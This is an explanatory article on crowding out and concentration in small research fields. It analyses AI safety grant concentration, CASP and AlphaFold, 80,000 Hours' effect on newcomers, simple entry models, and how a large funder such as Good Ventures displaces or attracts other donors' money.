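# Crowding out and concentration of effort in small research fields dominated by one organisation

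## What counts as a small field with a dominant organisation

In some research fields, one foundation pays for most of the work or one laboratory produces most of the results. Most fields have many funders and employers, none of which matters much to the whole. A dominant organisation can bring money and people to a subject that had neither, but it can also deter others, who think the work is already covered or that they cannot compete. Economists call this deterrent effect *crowding out*, a fall in others' effort caused by one organisation's presence or announced plans. *Crowding in* is a rise with the same cause. Much of the research on both concerns *entry*, which happens when a person, group or funder starts work in a field where it was not active before.

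A *small field* is a research area with so few funders, employers or groups that one organisation's decision visibly changes the total effort. This definition doesn't depend on the number of researchers, because a field of 100 people with forty independent funders would not be small in the sense that matters for crowding out. The historian of science Derek Price estimated that a scientific specialty has about 100 scientists, but Wray (2009) argued in *Rethinking the size of scientific specialties* that this estimate is flawed.

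AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, counts as a small field with a dominant organisation even though it is expected to receive well over $1 billion in grants in 2026. Its largest funder is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff wrote that one new grantmaker would likely direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. They had reason to make the vacancy sound important, but $30 million is about 5% of what the field's main funders gave in 2025, so one appointment at one organisation can noticeably change that total.

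### Four kinds of dominance

A *dominant organisation* supplies a large share of a field's money, jobs or results, and no other organisation could quickly replace it. It may dominate as a funder, deciding whose work continues, or as an employer, so that people who leave it have few other places to go. Economists call a market with one buyer a *monopsony*, and the word fits a field with one main funder or employer. An organisation may also dominate by producing the results that everyone else builds on, or by choosing the field's problems and how to judge work on them.

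Different organisations hold these roles in protein structure prediction, the task of computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The questions come largely from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a blind contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers find structures that experimenters are about to publish and release only the sequences (CASP, 2026). Independent assessors later compare the submitted models with the experimental results. The organisers also choose the categories. For the 2026 round they added immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to its target, because current methods predict them poorly. More than 100 research groups take part, and a group must submit an abstract of its methods to be given a talk at the conference.

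CASP has this influence on very little money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sponsor it, and an NIH grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, shows an award of $638,990 for fiscal 2024. CASP does not employ the competitors or produce the predictions. Google DeepMind was the outstanding producer for some years, and its AlphaFold2 program dominated the 2020 round. At the 2026 round, a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including in the new immune-complex category, according to Mao and Yang's (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. Several first places in one contest do not make that team dominant, but they show that the lead in results can change hands while CASP continues to set the prediction tasks.

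In AI safety, Coefficient Giving is the main funder, while a large share of the researchers work at Anthropic, an AI company.

### Concentrated money and concentrated effort

*Concentration* can mean that a few organisations hold most of a field's resources, or that most of its research effort goes into a few approaches. People often infer one from the other, but either can occur without the other.

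Coefficient Giving funds groups that do quite different work, though every one of them needed its approval. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory that studies how to control AI systems. Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI progress, gets $68 million over three years. Another $10 million helps the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into the field.

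Protein structure prediction has the opposite pattern. Its hundred or so groups work all over the world, but CASP attributes the recent jumps in accuracy mainly to deep learning, "particularly AlphaFold2 and other methods built around it". The organisers saw signs of a plateau in 2024 and chose the 2026 categories to push groups towards problems where deep learning has not yet succeeded.

A field can be concentrated by one measure and dispersed by another, so anyone reporting a figure for concentration has to say what they counted. Suppose ten funders each supply a tenth of a field's money and all back the same approach. The field is then about as dispersed as a small field gets when measured by funder, but completely concentrated when measured by approach. The reverse would be true if a single funder supplied all the money and split it equally among ten approaches.

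### Share and the Herfindahl index

The simplest measure is one organisation's percentage *share* of the field's total money, staff or results. The *Herfindahl index* also reflects how the other organisations divide the remainder. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), an explanation for merger cases, defines it as the sum of the squared percentage shares. Four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent give 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The index approaches zero with many equal actors and reaches 10,000 with only one. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same figure, which is easier to picture. An index of 2,600 corresponds to a little under four.

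Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate both measures for AI safety. Manifund is a platform for public grantmaking, and its bulletin of 1 November 2026 lists thirteen funders' giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026. The squares below use unrounded shares.

| Funder | 2025, $m | Share, % | Squared | 2026 (expected), $m | Share, % | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
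| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2 | 5,218 | 1,000 | 54.0 | 2,916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 13.5 | 182 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6 | 112 | 200 | 10.8 | 117 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3 | 28 | 100 | 5.4 | 29 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | – | 100 | 5.4 | 29 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2 | 38 | 64 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 2.4 | 6 |
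| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6 | 7 | 40 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8 | 3 | 20 | 1.1 | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0.6 | 0 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | – | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1 | 1 | 8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **566.2** | **100** | **5,408** | **1,852** | **100** | **3,297** |

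Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, and the index falls from about 5,400 to about 3,300, or from the equivalent of 1.9 equal funders to 3.0. Over the same period, Coefficient's giving more than doubles, and its lead over the next largest funder widens from $349 million to $750 million. Its share falls only because the other twelve funders' combined giving grows faster, from $157 million to $852 million. A falling share therefore doesn't show that a dominant organisation has pulled back, or that many new funders have entered. In a summer version of the digest, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the compiler remarked that apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

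Both figures are far above 1,800, the level at which US merger authorities call a market highly concentrated. That threshold is a rule of thumb for companies that sell things, and exceeding it doesn't show whether research suffers. Merger practice is more useful as a guide to setting boundaries. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, officials must define a "relevant market" before they calculate shares within it. The market in the table is grants from thirteen funders, which is narrower than the field of AI safety.

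### What the table misses

Manifund warns that some money may be counted twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants, and part of that may be counted again in BlueDot's own row. Manifund expects this to have little effect on the overall picture, and BlueDot is too small for the effect to be large.

Separate rows can also share a donor. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures, although Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that funding from other donors more than doubled. Moskovitz also pays $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. The fund's older backer, Jaan Tallinn, pays $34 million, about what the whole fund gave in 2025. So nearly all of the fund's growth comes from one of Coefficient's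 main donors and is not new independent money. Adding the $29 million to Coefficient's billion raises the share by less than two percentage points.

The table also has gaps. It has no 2025 entry for Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Manifund left out other sources entirely, including $7 million of grants from the Future of Life Institute in 2025 and Nvidia's promise of computing worth $250 million over five years. Manifund's wider database of grants, described in *Announcing Trace*, covered more than 700 funders when it opened in August 2026, but some of its totals are guesses and AI assigned most of its cause labels, according to Manifund's *Trace* (2026).

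The largest omission is what AI companies spend on salaries and computing for their own safety teams, along with the budgets of government institutes and research agencies, because none of this is grants from these funders. The bulletin gives no total for this spending. Coefficient's share would fall below half if the omitted spending came to about $150 million in 2026, and below a third if it came to about $1.15 billion.

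The funding figures are also uncertain. Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, while Manifund got $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists. Using the lower figure and counting a full $30 million from Astralis, Coefficient still accounts for 65% of the 2025 total. The 2026 forecasts are less reliable. An earlier table in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) listed Longview, which advises large donors, as giving $350 million in 2026, but by November the figure was $200 million. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants behind it. Coefficient's 2026 share would be 50% with the earlier Longview figure, or 62% with nothing from the OpenAI Foundation. The estimates are too uncertain to describe its share much more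 precisely than "more than half".

### The replacement test

Neither number shows what would happen to a research group if its main funder withdrew. A third measure, the *replacement test*, is whether anyone else could then become the group's majority funder.

The Herfindahl index can rise even when a grantee's alternatives improve. If the 46% of 2026 giving outside Coefficient all came from one rival, the index would rise from 3,297 to about 5,030, indicating a more concentrated field, yet a grantee that lost Coefficient's support could take a large request to that rival. With the same 46% spread over twelve funders, the index is lower, but the grantee may have nowhere to take a large request.

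Redwood Research, for example, has a grant of more than $35 million a year, so a new majority funder would need to give about $18 million a year. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, expects to give up to $100 million in 2026 but caps its grants at $15 million. Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe. The OpenAI Foundation has enough money, but AI safety groups have no way to apply for it. The foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, which a group that scrutinises AI companies might see as a reason to refuse its money. Longview could probably provide that much if its donors agreed.

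Other funders could rescue one grantee more easily than they could replace Coefficient. If Coefficient had left the field in 2025, replacing just over half of its grants would have taken about $205 million, more than the $157 million that all the other listed funders gave in total. On the 2026 forecasts, replacing the same share would cost $500 million, or 59% of what the other funders expect to give. They could in theory pay this, but they would have to drop most of their existing grantees. They would also need more staff, since Manifund estimates that Coefficient has 75 of the roughly 140 full-time staff at the thirteen funders. By this test, Coefficient was irreplaceable in 2025 and is nearly so in 2026, a much smaller change than the fall in the index suggests.

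The same test applies to an organisation that is the main source of a field's results rather than its majority funder. In August 2026 Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reported that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold group. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, doubted that this would slow the work, because others were now doing it too. Some of those others exist because of DeepMind's dominance. Drug companies helped pay for OpenFold, an open replica of AlphaFold, so that they wouldn't depend on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. DeepMind had also made AlphaFold3's code available, along with its model weights for academic research. A producer that kept everything secret would have been harder to replace.

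### The counterfactual

All three measures describe how a field is arranged. Crowding out is a causal claim, so establishing it also requires a *counterfactual*, an account of what would have happened if the organisation had not acted.

Let D be the dominant organisation's spending, O₁ what everyone else spends, and O₀ what they would have spent if the organisation weren't there. Crowding out means that O₀ is larger than O₁, and the organisation's net addition to the field is D − (O₀ − O₁). For AI safety in 2026, D is about $1,000 million and O₁ about $850 million, but Manifund's table doesn't show O₀. If the others would have given $1,050 million without Coefficient, its spending displaced $200 million and added a net $800 million. If they would have given only $550 million, its spending drew in $300 million and added a net $1,300 million.

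Other donors' giving rose steeply while Coefficient's did, but that doesn't show whether Coefficient influenced them. Coefficient explains its own expansion partly by rapid progress in AI, which other donors can also see and might have acted on anyway. So anyone who claims that a dominant organisation crowded others out, or drew them in, has to give evidence about the one quantity nobody can observe, O₀, which is what the others would have done if it had stayed away.

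## How an established organisation discourages newcomers

Some people deterred by a dominant organisation can explain why they stayed away. An organisation *crowds out an entrant* when its presence or announced plans cause a newcomer to start work in the field later than they otherwise would have, or not at all. This excludes people who drop a plan for lack of time and people who were never going to start. The field doesn't necessarily lose anything, since a newcomer who would only have repeated finished work may do more good elsewhere.

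### "80k has it covered"

Others often assume that the organisation is dealing with the problem, so they look for something else to do. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, thinks it had this effect in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to its article *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, which Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel first published in 2018, 80,000 Hours delayed others in the community from starting similar projects by saying that it would research careers.

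An organisation may overrate its own influence, and the article names no project that would have started sooner. But in 2022 the head of 80,000 Hours' one-on-one advising team reported hearing the same thing from people outside the organisation. *80k would be happy to see more projects in the careers space* describes people who thought a new project shouldn't be about careers because "80k has it covered", and others who worried that staff at 80,000 Hours would take it badly.

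How much harm the assumption does depends on who steps back. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a first-year medical student who comes across an injured pedestrian, announces that they know first aid and starts treatment. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that somebody has taken charge, and doesn't call. The student appears to be helping, but without the student the patient might have had an experienced doctor. This sort of harm is hard to detect, since bystanders see the first aid and not the ambulance that never came. (The ambulance is also free to go to someone else, possibly someone in a worse state, as the article concedes.)

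Projects that someone announces but never carries out are worse, because they keep others away and contribute nothing. 80,000 Hours heard from several people who didn't want to start a local effective altruism group because one already existed. The existing group was then neglected or stopped.

An organisation that publishes what it won't do can weaken the assumption that it has its field covered. In April 2020 80,000 Hours said that more than half of its effort went to English speakers aged 20 to 35 who might enter its priority careers, and that it could speak to only about 20% of the people who applied for advice. The gaps it listed included people over 35, people wanting advice in other languages, and careers in global health or against factory farming. Two brothers in Israel, Omer and Sella Nevo, read the list, contacted 80,000 Hours and launched a more general careers organisation, Probably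 Good, later that year. One of the founders afterwards said they had worried about the reaction but found everyone at 80,000 Hours very supportive.

It's hard to say how much 80,000 Hours' list contributed. The Nevos had felt the need for such an organisation for a while. *What career advice gaps are you trying to fill?* (Agarwalla, 2020) asked other groups what they were working on, and a new nonprofit called Animal Advocacy Careers replied. But the list had already mentioned a recently launched careers organisation for animal advocacy. Two years later, people were still saying that 80,000 Hours had career advice covered.

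### Hiring, credit and quality

Established organisations may already employ the people who could found a rival. The author of the post *There should be more AI safety orgs*, who had recently started the research organisation Apollo Research, estimated that the field then had 100 to 500 full-time researchers. According to the post, people with experience of leading research had usually gained it at another organisation or in academia, and the big laboratories then hired them, so they rarely founded anything. *AI safety undervalues founders*, by someone who helped build the training programme MATS, adds that research jobs offered higher pay, more status and better access to offices and advisers than founding did.

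Both authors had started or built organisations of the kind they wanted more of, and both admitted the bias. Their complaint also concerns several employers, not a single dominant one. Hiring also differs from the first route because the would-be founder still works on the problem, so the number of independent groups falls but total effort may not.

Other newcomers stay out because they expect to lose. A problem worth pursuing alone can be a bad bet if several top teams are racing for it, as *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) points out, and such races for priority have costs of their own. Even a claim with no work behind it can put people off. The mathematician David Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, tells of announcing a theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, after already leaving academia to found a startup. Bessis hoped that some young mathematician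 would write up the proof, and later concluded that claiming the result had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". The claim had taken most of the credit and left all of the work. (Lack of interest could also explain why nobody did it, although Bessis thought the result compelling.)

Newcomers may also fear that the organisation will work faster or better than they can. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that this had wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*. Terence Tao similarly told Bumiller, in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, that young mathematicians may lose years of work. Mathematicians also worry about credit: in September 2026, 25 of them complained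 in an open letter that AI-generated solutions often came out in a rush, with no time to cite earlier work, as Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reported.

These mathematicians were describing losses to people already in the field. It is too early for figures on whether fewer students will now enter it. Mathematics as a whole isn't a small field, but some of its specialties are, and a student choosing a thesis topic in one of them has good reason to ask whether OpenAI will get the results first.

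### Reputation and early choices

People who don't know a small field tend to judge it by the organisation they have heard of, which is likely to be the dominant one. If that organisation has a bad reputation, newcomers may avoid the whole field, including areas it never worked in. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was making money in order to give it away, and the fraud charges against him damaged the reputation of every cause he was associated with.

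The article also gives two hypothetical examples of less obvious harm. In one, a fundraiser with a half-considered idea puts off a group of rich donors, who then refuse to meet the next person with a similar plan. In the other, a promising graduate student first encounters a field through one of its many mediocre papers and goes elsewhere. 80,000 Hours expects such harm mainly in new fields where success is hard to measure and experts disagree, and regards global health as relatively safe. Reputation can also draw people into a field, since an organisation with an excellent name improves the standing of others working near it.

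An organisation that arrives early also influences how later entrants have to present their work. When 80,000 Hours was new, it promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. It wasn't confident that this was the best option, but the idea got easy publicity. Many people still took it for the organisation's main recommendation after several corrections. Early views become entrenched because journalists draw on earlier coverage and because a stated view attracts people who share it. A newcomer who would have framed the problem differently must then argue about the framing before starting work, and may decide not to try.

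Methods can become fixed without anyone deciding to exclude the alternatives. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, modelled laboratories whose practices affect how many of their students found their own laboratories. Practices that reliably produce success spread, while risky research spreads less because students often can't repeat its occasional great successes. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) compares control of a scientific problem by one institution or network to a monopoly, and recommends a kind of competition policy in which funders pay for independent checks and for several approaches to important problems.

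Fixed terms and methods also help some newcomers. A group that wants to try protein structure prediction doesn't have to invent a test or persuade anyone to accept it, because CASP already runs one. Groups whose ideas don't fit the test are at a disadvantage.

### When staying out is a mistake

A small model separates harmful crowding out from the sensible avoidance of duplication. Suppose that solving a problem is worth 100 and a second solution adds nothing. The organisation already at work, the incumbent, will solve it with probability p. A newcomer would solve it with probability 0.3, at a cost of 10. If the two chances are independent, the newcomer makes a difference only when it succeeds and the incumbent fails, which happens with probability 0.3(1 − p). Entry therefore adds

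100 × 0.3(1 − p) − 10 = 30(1 − p) − 10,

and this is positive when p is below 2/3.

| Incumbent's chance of success, p | Chance that at least one succeeds if the newcomer enters | Net value of entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 8 |
| 2/3 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | −4 |

If p is 0.8, the newcomer is right to stay out, because its entry would raise the chance of success by six points, which is worth 6 and costs 10. Now suppose that p is 0.4 but the newcomer believes it is 0.8. The newcomer still expects a loss of 4 and stays out, and the field forgoes a gain of 8. The two decisions look identical from outside, since in both a capable group looked at the field and concluded that the problem was already being handled. Telling them apart requires an estimate of p that doesn't come from the incumbent's publicity. The top row shows the abandoned project,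 where everyone who stays out gives up a gain of 20.

If success is worth V, the newcomer's chance of success is s and the cost of entry is c, entry is worthwhile when p is below 1 − c/(sV). Multiplying V by ten raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.97, so if the problem is important enough, the presence of a good organisation is a poor reason to stay away. However, the cost has to include the best other use of the newcomer's time, which makes it high for someone who could work on an equally important problem elsewhere. By contrast, *There should be more AI safety orgs* assumes that many of the people whom new AI safety organisations would employ could not otherwise contribute at all. With a cost of 2 instead of 10, the threshold in the original example is 0.93.

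A newcomer that estimates p correctly can also stay out when the field would benefit from its entry, because it cares about credit. Suppose it expects only half the credit even if it alone succeeds, since readers will attribute the result to the better-known organisation. If it values full credit at 100, its own return is 15(1 − p) − 10, which is positive only when p is below 1/3. When p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the newcomer would lose by entering even though the field would gain.

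The same calculation applies to hiring. Let p be 0.4 and suppose that the incumbent hires the newcomer's founder, at the same cost of 10. If the founder had started a rival instead, the chance that at least one organisation succeeded would have been 0.58. Hiring the founder is therefore better for the field only if it raises the incumbent's chance of success by more than 18 percentage points, which is a lot to expect of one hire at a large organisation.

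### If the two groups' chances are linked

Independence is the least realistic assumption, since two groups that use the same method will often fail for the same reason. Let x be the newcomer's chance of success when the incumbent fails. Entry then adds 100(1 − p)x − 10. Under independence, x is 0.3. If p is 0.4, a newcomer that copies the incumbent's method might have an x of 0.1, and its entry would lose 4. A newcomer whose method works mainly where the incumbent's fails could have an x of up to 0.5, with its overall chance of success still at 0.3, and its entry would add up to 20.

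At a p of 0.8 the effect is even stronger. The incumbent fails only a fifth of the time, and a newcomer with a 0.3 chance overall could in principle succeed in every one of those cases. Its entry would then add 10, where the simple model gave a loss of 4. Whether a newcomer should enter thus depends less on how good the incumbent is than on how different the newcomer is. An incumbent that fixes a field's methods does damage here that the count of entrants won't reveal, because it lowers x for everyone who does come in. (A copy still has one use that the model ignores. It can show that the first result was wrong.)

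The model also assumes that neither group affects the other's work. If the newcomer publishes useful results, or competition makes the incumbent work harder, p may rise. If it rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the chance that someone succeeds becomes 0.93, and entry is worth 3 instead of −4. But the newcomer may also recruit the incumbent's best staff. If that cuts p from 0.4 to 0.2, the chance that someone succeeds rises only from 0.40 to 0.44, and entry is worth −6 instead of 8. 80,000 Hours calls this resource diversion and warns new projects about it. It thinks the danger is greatest when a founder is an unusually good salesperson.

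### Kokotajlo and Oprea's argument

The incumbent also had to decide at some point whether to start. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, are concerned with that decision. Effective altruists often hold that the best charitable projects do vastly more good than the average one. Kokotajlo and Oprea reply that the worst projects may do harm on the same scale, and one of their reasons is crowding out. With one unstated step added as premise 4, the argument runs:

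1. A person takes up a goal that would be enormously valuable to reach.
2. There is some chance that others would have reached it without this person.
3. There is some chance, perhaps a smaller one, that the person's effort prevents theirs or makes it less effective. Someone more competent might otherwise have noticed the need.
4. In some of those cases the person fails.

So the project can backfire, and the loss is as large as the success would have been.

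Premise 1 only determines which cases the argument covers. Premise 2 is weakest in the smallest fields, because few others are in a position to reach the goal soon. Over decades, it becomes more plausible that somebody else would have reached it, but somebody may also still reach it after the first attempt fails, in which case the loss is a delay. The full loss occurs only if nobody tries again or they try too late. This is most plausible where failure is hard to see, as with the dormant local groups.

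The evidence for premise 3 is the experience of 80,000 Hours, which at least shows that newcomers hold back. They don't always do so permanently, since Probably Good was eventually founded.

The entry model gives a way to check how much the argument proves. Let q be the first person's chance of success, r the rival's, and d the chance that the first person's announcement keeps the rival out. Starting changes the chance that someone reaches the goal by

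q(1 − r) − dr(1 − q).

The first term covers cases where the person succeeds and the rival would have failed. The second covers cases where the person deters a rival who would have succeeded, and then fails. Kokotajlo and Oprea are right that almost any project runs the risk of the second kind of case. But even if deterrence is certain (d = 1), the expression is q − r, which is negative only when the rival is more likely to succeed. Starting is therefore harmful in expectation only if the rival is, in their words, "someone more competent".

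Suppose an incumbent has a 0.2 chance of success, and its announcement that it will try keeps out a newcomer with a 0.3 chance. The field's chance of success is then 0.2, when it would have been 0.3 if the incumbent had said nothing and stayed out. If the newcomer might enter anyway, the announcement lowers the field's chance only when the probability of putting the newcomer off exceeds 58%. Below that, the gain from both possibly trying outweighs the risk of losing the newcomer.

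Hoffman raises a different objection in *GiveWell*, a critique of the charity evaluator of that name. People whose place someone else has taken "don't just go home and sulk"; they work on something else. Since their first choice resembled the other person's, the two are probably looking for similar things, and their second choice should be of similar value. If so, most of the loss disappears. But this is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the best projects do vastly more good than the average, because a person's second-best project may then be worth a small fraction of the best. Hoffman's objection is therefore much weaker for the exceptional projects that Kokotajlo and Oprea have in mind than for ordinary ones.

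### Waiting for someone better

All this could persuade a capable person to do nothing. 80,000 Hours says it is also bad when qualified people notice a gap and leave it because they think others are handling it or because they are waiting for somebody better. It expected its warnings to have the most effect on cautious readers, who need them least.

Waiting is sometimes the better choice. If the newcomer can see whether the incumbent has failed and start only then, it commits resources only when they are needed. This is worth 20(1 − p), or 12 when p is 0.4, compared with 8 for starting at once. But if the delay destroys more than about 22% of the value of success, it is better to start immediately. Waiting also depends on being able to see that the incumbent has failed, which isn't possible in many small fields.

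The discouragement gets worse when several people wait for each other. *There should be more AI safety orgs* describes a possible "stand-off" in which funders waited for good proposals while potential founders hesitated to make any because they saw less money available. The author also thought that many people were "lurking", unwilling to found an organisation but ready to join one quickly if somebody else committed. If so, an announcement that turns away one founder may bring in several employees, and the net effect could be crowding in. The author was judging partly from Apollo's own applicants, and had no solid method for estimating that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places.

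Better information about p helps prevent both mistakes. 80,000 Hours advises anyone with a plan to ask around for similar ones before announcing it, to consider merging them, and to be honest about how likely they are to follow through. It also advises anyone who finds a gap in a delicate field to find out why more experienced people have left it open, because they may have already tried the idea or know of a flaw in it. The incumbent usually knows more about p than anyone outside. For the local groups that had stopped meeting, a notice saying so would have been enough.

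## Whether a large funder replaces or attracts other money

Donors, like newcomers, may stay out of a field because someone else already seems to be covering it. Suppose a project needs $10 million and two foundations each want it to go ahead. Once one of them pays the full amount, the other can spend its money elsewhere, so the project receives no more than it would have with one willing donor. But a large gift can also persuade others that a project deserves their money. Economists have a precise theory of displacement and plenty of evidence on both outcomes, but very little of that evidence comes from fields with only a few funders.

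### The neutrality result

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models voluntary gifts to a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it, whoever paid. Each donor divides their wealth between themselves and the good, treating the others' gifts as fixed. The model has exactly one equilibrium, a set of gifts in which no donor would want to change their own after seeing the others. If a little wealth moves from one donor to another, and all of them go on giving, the total given stays the same. Economists call this *neutrality*. It holds only if donors know what the others give and don't mind whose money pays for the good.

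Suppose two donors, A and B, each have $30 million and support the same project. Each wants to maximise the amount they keep multiplied by the total the project receives. A donor achieves this by giving until the two amounts are equal, so A and B each give $10 million and keep $20 million, and the project gets $20 million. The government then taxes each of them $3 million and grants the $6 million to the project. If they still gave $10 million each, the project would have $26 million and each donor only $17 million, so each cuts their gift to $7 million. The project again has $20 million, and private gifts have fallen by exactly the amount of the grant.

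A foundation spends its own money instead of taxing the other donors, so each dollar it gives displaces less than a dollar of theirs. If it gives the project $6 million, A and B each cut their gifts by $2 million and the total rises to $22 million, so two thirds of the grant has displaced other money. With n identical other donors, the displaced share is n/(n + 1), which is half with one other donor and 91% with ten. In this model, a new foundation therefore displaces less in a field that has few donors. Once the foundation gives $30 million, A and B have stopped giving, so each further dollar raises the total by a full dollar, but the foundation is then the project's only funder.

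### Why real donors don't behave like this

*Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) points out that full displacement requires donors to care only about results. Many people also enjoy giving, or like others to see them give, and someone else's gift provides neither benefit. Andreoni calls the private pleasure "warm glow". If we add it to the example by multiplying each donor's product by the square root of their own gift, the taxed $6 million displaces about $4.3 million. A foundation's staff may get little pleasure from giving, but they may well want the foundation's name on a success.

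Donors also disagree about what to fund. A donor who thinks the dominant organisation has chosen the wrong approach has no reason to treat its grants as a substitute for their own. But if the two donors agree on one project and disagree on another, a large grant to the shared project lets the smaller donor move money to the disputed one. *Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) showed that with many public goods, voluntary giving typically produces the wrong mix of goods as well as too little in total.

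Donors may also hold back because they are unsure whether a project will work, or even start. If a new laboratory has high fixed costs that no donor can cover alone, each may withhold money for fear that the laboratory will never be finished. According to Andreoni, fundraisers deal with this by collecting about 30% of the target from a few large donors before they announce a campaign. A large early gift reduces the risk for other donors, so it may attract money they would otherwise have withheld.

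### GiveWell and Good Ventures

For years GiveWell recommended charities both to the public and to Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main donor. In 2014 GiveWell expected Good Ventures to give somewhat more than all individual donors combined. If Good Ventures waited until the end of December and then topped up every charity to its funding target, an individual's gift would only save Good Ventures money, but if Good Ventures held back, good projects might be underfunded.

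GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) illustrates the problem using two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill the same funding gap. Each does better by hiding their plans and waiting for the other to pay. GiveWell's remedy was for Good Ventures to announce its grants before individuals did most of their giving.

One donor tested this policy by privately telling GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million in all. If it counted the donor's money towards that target, the gift would add nothing to SCI's total. If the donor had kept quiet, SCI would have ended up with about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway, at $6.8 million, and the donor agreed. The gift therefore added about $500,000 to SCI's total, half of what it would have added if the donor had not told GiveWell.

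A year later, GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three policies for Good Ventures. Under "funging", from "fungible", it would fill whatever funding gap individuals left. Under "matching", it would give a dollar for each dollar individuals gave, and under "splitting", it would commit in advance to a fixed share of the gap. The table applies these policies to a charity with a $10 million gap, with Good Ventures' share set at half.

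| Policy | Total if individuals give $3m | Total if individuals give $4m | Effect of the extra $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | $10m | $10m | $0 |
| Matching | $6m | $8m | $2m |
| Splitting | $8m | $9m | $1m |

Only funging fills the gap, but it leaves individuals with no reason to give. Matching rewards individuals for giving, but lets them decide how much Good Ventures spends and on which charities. GiveWell chose splitting, except for the best opportunities, which it wanted Good Ventures to fund in full. Its formula took the larger of all the $24.9 million in "must-fund" gaps and half of a wider set of gaps worth about $89 million, which came to $44.4 million. GiveWell worried that if Good Ventures filled every gap, the charities would lose tens of millions of dollars a year in individual donations, along with any growth in those donations.

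Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, argued that a donor of Good Ventures' size should pay more than 80% of a funding gap rather than half. Hoffman also thought that partial funding misled small donors, who would infer that money was scarcer than it was. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) found that splitting stops small donations from replacing Good Ventures' money only when the opportunity disappears at the end of the year. If an unfilled gap carries over, a small donor's dollar makes next year's gap a dollar smaller. Good Ventures, paying half, then gives 50 cents less next year, 25 cents less the year after, and so on until it has saved nearly the whole dollar.

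In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended that Good Ventures give $50 million to the top charities. He still favoured splitting for hard coordination problems, but no longer used it to set this sum. The main new consideration was a tentative guess that money saved for later would do more good than gifts to those charities now. GiveWell later estimated that it had left more than $100 million of very strong opportunities unfilled that year, partly because it had expected less money from Good Ventures. Good projects were therefore underfunded, though mostly for reasons other than the fear of discouraging small donors.

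### What happens to the displaced money

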